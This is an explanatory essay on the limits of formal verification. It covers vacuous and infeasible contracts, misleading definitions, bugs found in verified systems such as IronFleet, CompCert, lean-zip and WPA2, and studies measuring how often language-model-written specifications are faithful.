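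Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory found an efficient way to detect such passes for a restricted class of formulas, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended it to a much larger class. In their approach, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. To test the example, the tool replaces "an acknowledgement follows" with a statement that is never true. The altered formula can hold only if no request ever arrives, so if the system satisfies it too, the original pass was vacuous.

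The test also works on recordings of a running system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses the rule that every request in the first five time units must receive an acknowledgement within ten. The altered formula is that no request occurs in the first five units, so any recording that satisfies it provides no evidence about acknowledgements.

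Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added, in a passage quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. These findings come from one laboratory's experience with hardware, so the rate may be quite different for software contracts. Commercial model checkers now look for vacuous passes as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

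A non-vacuous pass may still be weak evidence that the real system is correct. A single request in the model is enough to make the result depend on the acknowledgement, even if the model omits most of the situations the real system will face. The vacuity test also won't detect that a formula requires an acknowledgement eventually when it should require one within a second.

### Contracts that demand too much

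Some contracts are so strong that no program can meet them. The check is to prove that every input the precondition allows has at least one acceptable output:

> for every x, if P(x) holds, then there is some y for which Q(x, y) holds.

*Theory of Programs* (2015) calls a specification feasible if every allowed input has at least one output that satisfies it. Strict sorting, for example, is infeasible. An engineer who has proved that a program meets its specification and always finishes doesn't need to prove feasibility separately, since the program's result is the required output. The proof that it finishes is essential because, under Hoare's rules, a program that loops forever meets even an impossible specification.

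If the assumptions of a proof contradict each other, a tool can prove anything from them, so every program seems correct, whereas no program can meet a contradictory postcondition. The three groups of students in the sorting exercise got vacuous proofs this way. Engineers can test for contradictory assumptions by asking the tool to prove something absurd, such as 0 = 1. A successful proof shows that the assumptions are contradictory, but a failed one doesn't show that they are consistent, because the tool may have missed the contradiction. Misu and colleagues get a similar safeguard from their paired proofs, one that a contract accepts an output and one that it rejects it. When the contract relies on helper functions with contracts of their own, they count a test only if exactly one of the two proofs succeeds, since contradictory helper contracts could let a verifier prove both.

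Most contracts that are too strong are feasible, so finding the fault takes known good cases. For example, programs can meet the contract y = x + 1 in the table, but it rejects x + 2, which the requirement allows. Nair and colleagues note that a program that returns x + 1 is still correct. The extra strictness doesn't harm that program's users, but it matters when someone wants to replace the program with another good one that the contract forbids.

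The method only works if somebody knows which cases are good, and for most of its PDF files Galois couldn't tell.

### Definitions that do not mean what they seem to

A contract can also be wrong because of the definitions it uses, and a reader who checks only the main statement won't see the fault. Formal libraries contain many definitions that can cause this, because systems such as Lean and Rocq expect a function to return a result on every input, and library writers must choose one even where no sensible result exists. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers is also 0, and so is the number of elements in an infinite set. *AuXSpec* (2026), a system in which language models write Lean specifications, includes an instruction to keep such operations out of postconditions because they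 produce "a different specification, not a false one".

Suppose a shop's stock system has the postcondition "the stock after a sale equals the stock before it minus the quantity sold", where all three quantities are natural numbers and subtraction stops at 0. If the shop has 3 items and the system records a sale of 5, the postcondition requires the new stock to be 0. It therefore allows the shop to sell two items it doesn't have, which is easy to miss because the postcondition looks like ordinary bookkeeping.

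Engineers can find such faults by stating small theorems that should follow from the contract and trying to prove them. Here, the new stock plus the quantity sold should equal the old stock. The proof fails when 5 items are sold from a stock of 3, because the new stock is 0 and 0 + 5 is not 3. The engineer learns from this that subtraction stops at zero. Trying to prove small theorems can also reveal a missing clause. If the contract says only that "the output is in order", nobody can prove that the output is as long as the input, and the attempt shows why, since a program that returns the empty list also satisfies the contract.

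The method finds a fault only if the user thinks to check a property that the fault violates. The theorem "a sale never increases the stock" is true and easy to prove, but proving it does not reveal the fault.

An engineer can also try to prove a specification equivalent to a second one, as in the exercise with two definitions of "in order". This takes a proof in each direction, and if one fails, the place where it gets stuck often shows where the two versions differ. Nair and colleagues include this check among their measures, using a tool that searches for both proofs automatically. They treat a failed search as inconclusive because the tool can miss a proof even when the specifications are equivalent. In one case, a generated specification required the result to equal x + y, while the reference required that subtracting x and y from the result leave 0. These mean the same thing for integers,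 but the tool found no proof.

Comparing the wording of the two versions cannot replace a proof that they are equivalent. A specification of the integer square root scored only 0.435 out of 1 for similarity to the reference, although the tool proved the two equivalent. Some specifications got a perfect similarity score because the software had compared only fragments of them, such as the type of the result.

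The error may also be in the second specification. CLEVER, a published collection of Lean tasks, judges specifications by whether they are equivalent to a hidden reference. Its reference for the area of a triangle was meant to treat a base of zero separately from any other base. A misplaced condition put both cases under "if the base is zero", so the reference accepts every answer for any other base. Nair and colleagues point out that a program could return 999 as the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3 and still satisfy the reference. The language model's specification correctly required 3, but no valid proof could show it was equivalent to the reference.

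### Misread intent

A contract can be feasible, determine a single output and use sound definitions, yet still describe a different task from the one the user had in mind. In the Dafny collection, one exercise was to remove every number that occurs more than once, but GPT-4 wrote a contract for keeping one copy of each. Lahiri's soundness test caught this because the collection included examples of correct answers. Without such examples, someone has to ask the user what they intended.

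TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and others, uses a language model to write several candidate programs and tests from a user's request. To find a useful question, it looks for inputs on which the programs disagree. It then shows the user a proposed test, which the user answers with yes, no or undefined, and discards the programs that don't fit the answer. For a request to find the elements two lists share, one proposed test gives [2, 2] as the result for the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. A user who answers no has decided that the result should not contain repeats, perhaps without having thought about it before.

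*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that TiCoder proposed a test matching the user's intent in its first question for 61 percent of the programming problems in one standard collection and 73 percent in another. Within ten questions, the figures rose to 87 and 96 percent.

A later study, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), had 15 professional developers judge code written by AI. They judged it correctly 40 percent of the time without TiCoder and 84 percent with it. TiCoder also significantly reduced mental effort, but didn't significantly change the time taken. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so the size of the improvement may differ for larger programs. An improvement is still plausible, because a developer answering a question about [2, 2] has to judge only one case, while a developer reading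 a contract has to think about all inputs at once.

TiCoder works on programs and tests, but its method would also suit contracts. An engineer could collect several candidate contracts, find an output that some accept and others reject, and show it to the user. The failed uniqueness proofs described above produce the same kind of question from a single contract.

The method asks the user only about cases where the candidates differ. If every candidate counts code points in leftpad, no test will separate them, and the user will never be asked how to count accents. Users can also answer wrongly, especially about cases they are considering for the first time.

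Other researchers have tried to check specifications without involving the user. Clover, which Sun, Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, checks whether an English description, a program and a formal contract all agree. A verifier compares the program with the contract. For comparisons that involve English, a language model rewrites one item in the form of another, and Clover checks whether the new version matches the existing one. The idea is that separate mistakes in the three would rarely coincide, so agreement suggests that all three are right.

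That reasoning depends on the mistakes being independent. "Remove duplicates" is consistent with either reading, so a program and a contract that share the wrong reading match both each other and the text. Participants in the seminar reported by Chechik and colleagues worried that a single language model writing both the code and the specification could make the same mistake in each, and they recommended using different models to check one another. Different models may still share a misreading if it is the more common meaning of the words.

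### What each check needs from a trusted source

Some of these checks need only the specification, and others are only as good as the examples or answers that somebody supplies.

| Check | What has to come from a trusted source |
|---|---|
| The precondition holds for some input | Nothing |
| Every allowed input has an acceptable output | Nothing |
| Only one output qualifies | Nothing to run the proof; the user's judgment if it fails |
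| Vacuity detection in model checking | A faithful model of the system |
| Soundness on tests | Inputs with correct outputs |
| Altered outputs | Correct outputs, and alterations that are really wrong |
| Coverage of required inputs | A list of inputs the program must handle |
| Small theorems | The choice of theorems |
| Equivalence with a second specification | The second specification |
| Questions to the user | The user's answers |
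| Agreement of text, program and contract | The text, and a reliable comparison with it |

The checks marked "nothing" work on any contract, whoever wrote it, and they find contracts that are empty, impossible or vague. They cannot determine whether a precise contract describes the right task.

Checking a specification against its intent requires examples or answers from someone who knows the intent, or from something that already implements it. Misu and colleagues got their correct outputs by running an existing program for each task. This works well when an engineer wants to specify software that people already rely on, although any wrong outputs caused by bugs in that program will be treated as correct. New software has no such program, so a person has to write the examples by hand. If the same person writes the contract and the examples, a single misunderstanding can put the same error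 in both, and the contract will pass.

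## Where verified systems have failed

A verified system can fail while its proof remains valid, because something else in the trusted base was wrong. The known failures have four kinds of cause. Sometimes the specification is wrong or incomplete. Sometimes the developers made a false assumption about the machine, the network or the underlying software. Unverified code that runs beside the verified part can also have ordinary bugs. Finally, the tools that check proofs may report success when there is no proof.

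Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found all four in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service on several machines so that it survives if one crashes. Chapar stores data on several machines and is supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect before its cause. Each system had a machine-checked proof, and the code ranged from 20,000 lines for Chapar to 54,000 for Verdi.

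Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications. They also ran the servers under a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made calls to the operating system fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code | 5 | A server takes part of a request for the whole request |
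| Disk storage and recovery | 3 | A server erases old data before it has saved the new data |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | A server tries to send more data than fits in one message |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification lets a server carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

### Unverified code beside the proof

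Eleven of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi had eight, Chapar had three, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none. In all eleven cases, the verified part depended on behaviour that the layer didn't provide.

Verdi's servers, for example, saved a full copy of their data after every 1,000 events. The code emptied the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it didn't treat these characters specially when they occurred in a client's own text. A client could therefore ask for a value under a name that contained a line break and a second command, and the server would carry out both commands. It then sent two answers where the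 client expected one, so later requests received answers to other requests.

Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang, which is particularly bad in systems meant to keep a service running through crashes.

CompCert, the verified C compiler, had a similar weakness. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. If one output differed from the others, the compiler that produced that version was probably wrong. The method needs no specification of the right answer, but it needs test programs with only one correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined and 52 more for which a compiler may choose among several results, so Csmith had to write programs that didn't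 depend on any of them.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, at some point produced a wrong program without warning. One test function for CompCert checked whether −1 is at most the value of a logical expression, which is always 0 or 1. The comparison is true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false, apparently because it treated −1 as a very large unsigned number.

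This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's front end, which reads the C code and prepares it for the later stages. The proof did not fully cover the front end. Partly in response to these bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to the conversions between number types that had caused them.

The pattern recurred in 2026 with lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. On its own this would be a weak specification, since two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it. The project has further theorems about the compression format. But the round-trip theorem applies only to files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send a file made some other way.

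kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs. The blogger gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tested the library 105,823,818 times. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. All this turned up two bugs.

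One bug was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file includes a field with the size of its compressed contents. The code set aside that much memory without comparing the field with the file's actual size, so a 156-byte file with several exabytes entered in that field made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program makes the comparison and handles such a file without trouble.

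### False assumptions about the surroundings

The other lean-zip bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around to a small number. The program then gets too little memory and may write far past the end of it, which is a well-known way for attackers to take control of a program. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file triggered the bug.

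According to kirancodes.me, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least April 2026. It therefore mattered even to people who didn't use lean-zip, and more theorems about lean-zip's code wouldn't have helped them.

Verdi's developers also relied on the machine having enough memory. When a server came back online, another server used a verified function to list the entries the first had missed. The function calls itself once per entry, and each call uses some of the memory known as the stack. After more than 500,000 missed requests, the stack ran out and the healthy server crashed. Rocq had guaranteed that the function returns a result on every input, but only on an ideal machine with unlimited memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim-layer bugs, although the function came from verified code. They thought it would be difficult to fix because someone would have to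 reason about memory use inside the proof.

CompCert had a gap in its formal definition of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the definition didn't limit the offset's size. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which doesn't fit, and still satisfy its correctness theorem. The developers had expected the assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, to reject such values. It did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program. The fault could equally count as a specification error, because CompCert's theorem guarantees correctness only relative to its definitions of C and the processor. John Regehr, who worked on the Csmith study, later said that people could gain confidence in those definitions by examining them in detail or, without using them, by comparing CompCert's output with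 that of other compilers.

Differences between mathematical numbers and computer numbers are another common source of failure. Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Its guarantees are usually theorems about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In a talk, the developers of Lean mention an attack by Ilya Mironov that used this difference to defeat the privacy guarantee. The theorems are still true, but they don't cover the floating-point programs he attacked. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses for differential privacy, draws its noise from distributions over whole numbers instead.

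No project can prove everything about its surroundings, but it can publish what it assumes. The seL4 kernel team stated in its 2009 paper that it assumed the C compiler, the hardware and the kernel's roughly 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Two years later, Yang and colleagues gave seL4 as an example of a verification effort that a faulty C compiler could undermine. Readers of the 2009 paper already knew about this risk and could look for a better compiler.

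The theorem didn't cover timing leaks either. The seL4 team had proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. That specification, like the password checker's, doesn't restrict running time. Suppose two programs share a processor's cache, a small memory that is faster than the main one. By timing its own memory accesses, one program may be able to tell which parts of the cache the other has used, and from that guess at the other's data. A later proof showed that the seL4 kernel stops information from passing between programs that should be separate, but it also left out timing.

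### Missing or empty requirements

IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to recognise requests they had already carried out. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and clients resend requests that seem to have got lost, so without this check a customer who asks once for a transfer of 100 euros might pay twice. IronFleet's code did make the check and handled repeated requests correctly. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in the specification by changing seven lines of the program to switch the check off, and the altered program still passed verification.

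The researchers confirmed the fault by proving a small theorem of the kind engineers use to test a specification. IronFleet came with an example application, a counter that goes up by one on request. They proved from the specifications of the counter and the servers that a single request could leave the counter at any value. They also built a tool that disables random pieces of the program and reports when the result still verifies. For the three functions they tried, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the check on repeated requests.

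IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, and they understood "linearizability", the guarantee they had set out to prove, as not covering repeated requests. An application built on IronFleet could check for repeats itself. They added a comment to the code explaining what the specification leaves out. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect such a library to handle repeats. The two sides disagreed about what users of the library could reasonably expect, not about the logic. A user who didn't ask might have wrongly assumed that IronFleet handled repeats.

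The other specification bug, in Chapar, was a plain mistake in a test program. The program was meant to verify that anyone who can see a post saying that a photo has been uploaded can also see the photo. After finding that the post said "Uploaded", it should have checked that the photo wasn't empty. Instead it checked that the post wasn't empty, so the check could never fail.

A missing requirement had much wider consequences in Wi-Fi. In 2017 most Wi-Fi networks used WPA2, a protocol that encrypts the traffic between a device and an access point, usually a router. When a device joins the network, the two exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake:

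1. The router sends a fresh random number.
2. The device sends back a random number of its own. Each side can now compute the same session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, which may come from the Wi-Fi password.
3. The router shows that it has computed the key. The device then installs the key, meaning that it gets ready to encrypt with it, and sets a packet counter to zero.
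4. The device confirms that it has done so, and the router installs the key too.

The counter goes up with every packet. To encrypt a packet, the device combines it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the current count. If the device encrypts two packets with the same key and count, it uses the same stream of bits for both, and an attacker who can guess what one packet contains can read the other.

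Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that researchers had proved for this design that the session key stays secret and that the encryption method is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade. Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found one that exploits the loss of the fourth message. When that message doesn't arrive, the router treats the third as lost and sends it again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero, so it encrypts new packets with counts it has already used. To cause this, an attacker positioned between the two only has to block the fourth message and pass on the repeated third one.

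The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about its secrecy remains true during the attack. The theorem didn't cover when, or how many times, a device installs the key. The encryption method had a precondition that the same count never occurs twice with one key, but the handshake had no postcondition to guarantee it.

In *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues ask whether, in such attacks, the system violates a required property or the required properties are insufficient. For key reinstallation, the required properties seem clearly insufficient. The weakness was in the Wi-Fi standard, so a program that followed the standard exactly would probably have been vulnerable, and a proof that it followed the standard would have given false comfort.

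The first repairs also rested on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed some, and the IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different one. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens got around the official repair in *Release the Kraken*. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) report in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* that new variants of the attack also defeated the repairs Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed.

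Cremers and colleagues built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to contain these attacks. It includes features that seem unrelated to security, such as a power-saving mode, because attackers had used them to trigger a reinstallation. Tools for analysing protocols traditionally assume that an attacker can read an encrypted message only with the key, which rules out any attack that works by repeating a count. Cremers and colleagues therefore let the attacker in their model exploit repeated counts. Without the repairs, the known attacks appeared in the model. They proved that, with certain later repairs, the keys stay secret and the two sides of the handshake authenticate each other. The proof covers only the protocol's design, so the software in a particular phone or router may still contain bugs.

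Unlike the other cases, the early Wi-Fi proofs were about a protocol rather than a program, and Cremers and colleagues describe the 2005 work on the handshake as proof sketches. But a proof checker would not have prevented this attack, because it would only have confirmed the same theorem about the same secret key.

### The tools that check proofs

The three tool bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study were simple. In one of them, IronFleet's developers checked their programs with a script that ran the verifier and read its messages. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier first reported zero errors and then reported the crash. The script stopped reading after the first message, so it reported success for any program, including one that asserted something false.

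The version of IronFleet that Fonseca and colleagues downloaded included a prover that always crashed, because someone had packaged it with libraries for a different type of machine. A second bug caused a crash to count as a pass, so a developer could have "verified" a whole project without running a single proof. On Linux and macOS, a third bug made the verifier report that the files had passed when a user interrupted it.

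None of these bugs was in the parts that reason about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend routinely testing the tools on programs that should fail, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed the faulty script.

In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the software security company Trail of Bits, presented a Lean proof of the theorem that fit in a screenshot, with the editor's checkmarks. A genuine formal proof, which Anthropic had announced, took 13 million lines. Trail of Bits had found a flaw in a function that extracts part of a text.

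Lean can evaluate such a function by applying its logical definition step by step, or by compiling and running it, which is faster. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. The short proof combined these results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and the proof used this one to derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

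Trail of Bits says Lean's kernel wasn't at fault. A proof that relies on running compiled code has to add an axiom that the compiled result is right. Lean's command for listing axioms showed this axiom alongside the three standard ones. Anyone who followed the manual's advice would have noticed it, but someone who looked only at the checkmarks would have been fooled. The Lean team merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

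A mismatch like this may be more serious for verified software than for mathematics. Engineers prove theorems about a program's logical definition, but users run the compiled version. A program that cuts up texts could have a flawless proof that uses only the standard axioms and still return the wrong text. Projects can change which tools they trust for this step, but they can't easily avoid trusting something. SampCert uses its own translator instead of Lean's compiler, so the translator becomes part of the trusted base. Microsoft engineers are rewriting SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying it with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into Lean functions. If Aeneas mistranslated a function, the engineers might prove a theorem about a slightly different program from the one that encrypts people's data.

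Proof checkers do sometimes have real faults, such as the one repaired in Lean 4.32.2. To catch them, the Lean developers check the same proofs with several kernels written independently in different languages. If the kernels disagree, at least one is wrong. Using several kernels probably wouldn't have stopped the short proof of Fermat's theorem, because every step after the added axiom was valid.

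### What the proofs kept out

The record also shows the value of verification. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols and found none, although these protocols are notoriously hard to get right. For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four widely used distributed systems without proofs. Twelve were in the corresponding protocol code, with at least one in each system.

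The study warns against comparing total bug counts. The unverified systems are much larger, have far more features and users, and came from big teams. The three verified prototypes are also a small sample. The comparison within the verified systems is more convincing, since the same people searched the same programs and found bugs only outside the parts that the proofs covered.

The evidence on CompCert is stronger. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, though they found bugs there in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler for which Csmith couldn't find a wrongly compiled program, after about six years of processor time. The result doesn't extend to all of C, because Csmith left out some important features, including floating-point numbers, strings and recursion, but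 the other compilers failed on programs with the same restrictions.

The 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, whereas zlib has had such errors for decades. Much of this difference is probably due to the Lean language, which prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs. The fuzzing tools also mainly checked for crashes and memory faults, so the runs are weaker evidence that the compressed data was always correct.

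Testing could also have found most of the bugs that the proofs missed. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the code where verified and unverified parts meet, which is usually only a few hundred lines long, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the strength of the verified parts to redundancy. A single programming mistake can cause a failure in ordinary software, but in verified code the specification or the tool must also have a fault that hides that mistake. For example, IronFleet's specification would not have caught a broken check on repeated requests, but the programmers had written the check correctly, so the gap never affected users.

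For the same reason, counts of failures probably understate how many specifications are faulty. People notice a bug in the shim layer when it crashes a server. But IronFleet's servers behaved correctly, so testing them would not have revealed what their specification left out. Fonseca and colleagues found the omission by reading the specification and asking what a user would expect.

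## What language models get wrong when they write specifications

The developers of IronFleet knew what their specification left out and could say so in a comment. When a language model writes a specification, perhaps nobody knows what is missing. Several groups have tried to measure how often such specifications are right. Most of the scores are low, but some are low because of the tools used to measure them.

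### Scores that depend on the prover

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that the best models have long been able to solve. In its evaluation, COINS, a model receives an exercise's English description and a correct Python solution, and writes a specification in Rocq. The specification must accept every correct output tested, 756 per exercise on average, and reject ten wrong outputs from deliberately broken versions of the solution.

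Showing that a specification accepts an output can require a proof, as in Lahiri's tests of Dafny contracts. Yang and colleagues used a language model to look for the proofs. They chose Gemini 3 Pro Preview because it did best in a trial on specifications written by human experts, and they gave it up to three attempts at each proof.

| Author of the specifications | Compiled | Accepted the first correct output | Passed all tests |
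|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 61% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 46% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 45% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 12% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 4% | 1.22% |
| Human experts | – | 76% | 30.49% |

The table probably overstates how often the models' specifications are wrong. The best model failed on nearly three quarters of the exercises, which are very easy, but the experts' specifications passed for only 50 of the 164. Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving wrote those specifications and reviewed one another's work, so it is hard to believe that 70 percent are wrong. In most of these cases, the specification was probably fine and Gemini failed to find a proof.

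Such failures matter more when an exercise has many tests, because a single missing proof fails the whole exercise. A prover that succeeded 99 percent of the time, with independent failures, would pass all 756 tests about once in 2,000 attempts. The real odds are much better because proofs for the same exercise resemble each other, but the share of the experts' specifications that passed still fell from 76 percent on the first test to 30 percent on all of them.

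With this prover, careful human work achieves about 30 percent. Gemini's 28 percent is close, but that doesn't make it the experts' equal. The six models together produced passing specifications for 59 exercises, and only 29 of these were among the 50 for which the experts' specifications passed. Whether a specification passes seems to depend a good deal on whether its form suits the prover. Rocq can simply compute recursive functions, and when Yang and colleagues tried a version of the experts' specifications without them, Gemini's success rate dropped noticeably.

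The test with wrong outputs may err in the opposite direction and make a weak specification look strict, because Yang and colleagues' procedure, like Lahiri's, counts a missing proof as a rejection. Every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed this test. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specifications are precise, but some of the rejections may only be missing proofs.

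The most common fault was that the specification didn't compile. The three strongest models produced 156 specifications that failed to compile. Of these, 45 percent mixed up types, for instance by using natural numbers where Rocq required integers. Another 22 percent used a library without importing it, and 17 percent defined a recursive function that Rocq couldn't confirm would finish. These faults waste effort, but they don't mislead anyone, because Rocq reports them at once.

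### When the program is wrong

COINS gives the model a correct program to work from. In practice, people verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct, and a faulty program could mislead whoever writes its specification.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The model received the problem text and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

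If the program is wrong, a faithful specification has to make the verification fail. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications of incorrect programs into four classes:

- correct: the specification describes the requirement, and verification fails;
- wrong: verification fails, but the specification doesn't match the requirement either;
- weak: verification succeeds because the specification is too loose to exclude the bug;
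- misled: verification succeeds because the specification describes what the faulty program does.

Suppose a program should return x + y but returns x − y. The postcondition "the result is a whole number" is weak because the wrong answer also satisfies it. The postcondition "the result is x − y" is misled by the bug. It is too weak because it accepts the wrong answer, and too strong because it rejects the right one.

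The 903 incorrect programs gave these results:

| Specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Not classifiable | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Did not compile | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. Verification succeeded in only 185 of the 2,709 attempts, but these are the dangerous cases, because the user receives a proof that a faulty program is correct. The specification copied the bug in 111 of them and was too loose to rule it out in the other 74.

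To judge how much a successful verification is worth, one also has to know how often correct programs passed. The study's figures allow the comparison:

| Author of the specifications | Correct programs that passed | Incorrect programs that passed | Incorrect share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 47% |

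With the two weaker models, a program that passed was about as likely to be incorrect as correct. The exact proportions depend on the collection, which has nearly two incorrect programs for every correct one.

The low number of incorrect programs that passed is also weak evidence that the specifications were good, because Frama-C could prove almost nothing about programs with nested loops. With GPT-5.5's specifications, none of the 307 incorrect programs of this kind passed, but only 5 of the 172 correct ones did. Proofs are much easier for programs without branches or loops. Of the 72 incorrect programs in that group, 9 passed with GPT-5.5's specifications and 29 with GPT-5.4-mini's. With better provers, more incorrect programs could therefore pass unless the specifications improve too.

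### How far to trust the labels

Wang and colleagues assigned the classes automatically. They ran each faulty program on up to 40 test inputs, with its specification as a run-time check, and counted how often the check raised an alarm. If verification had failed, they counted the specification as "correct" as long as it let through fewer than 60 percent of the program's wrong answers. This threshold is lenient, and the published rule also sets no limit on alarms for right answers, so a specification that rejected every answer would apparently qualify.

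To test the labels, people classified 50 specifications from each model. Their agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.51 and 0.57, or between 0.67 and 0.72 without the unclassifiable cases. Wang and colleagues had used the same comparison to set their thresholds, so agreement on new cases could be lower.

Human reviewers judged 15 of the 50 specifications from GPT-5.5 correct, while the automatic rule classified only 7 as correct. The rule couldn't classify 13 specifications, compared with 2 for the reviewers, which probably explains most of the gap. GPT-5.5 tends to write elaborate specifications with its own helper definitions and axioms, and the run-time check often can't handle them. Its true share of faithful specifications may well be above 26 percent.

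The human labels are also better evidence than a run-time check that specifications copy the bug more often than they are merely loose. The people who read the 150 specifications found 48 that copied the bug and 27 that were merely loose. A run-time check is poorly suited to telling the two apart, because a program that provably meets its specification should rarely fail the check.

### Why copying pays

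Copying the program into the specification makes the proof easier. For example, one of the correct programs solves a problem about a growing diamond of cells on a grid. The first diamond is a single cell, and each later one adds all the cells that touch the sides of the one before. The program returns the number of cells in the nth diamond, 2n(n − 1) + 1.

When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied the program's formula into the postcondition, "the result is 2n(n − 1) + 1", and Frama-C proved it immediately. A postcondition copied this way would have passed just as easily if the formula had been wrong. When GPT-5.5 also saw the problem, it described the diamond as the problem does, with one cell in the first diamond and 4(n − 1) more cells in the nth than in the one before. This is closer to what the user asked for, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the program's formula agrees with this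 description, so the verification failed.

The same thing happened across the 500 correct programs. Specifications written from the program alone passed 23 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when the model also had the requirement. When the model had the requirement and only the function's name and types, 9 percent passed. A developer who chose the method with the highest pass rate would withhold the requirement from the model, even though the requirement is the only description of what the program should do.

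Wang and colleagues tried to counter this with a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the model derives the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone before writing the full specification. In the second, it revises the specification in up to three rounds, using the verifier's messages. A language model acting as judge can end the revision even if verification still fails, because a specification that is faithful to the requirement should fail verification when the program is faulty.

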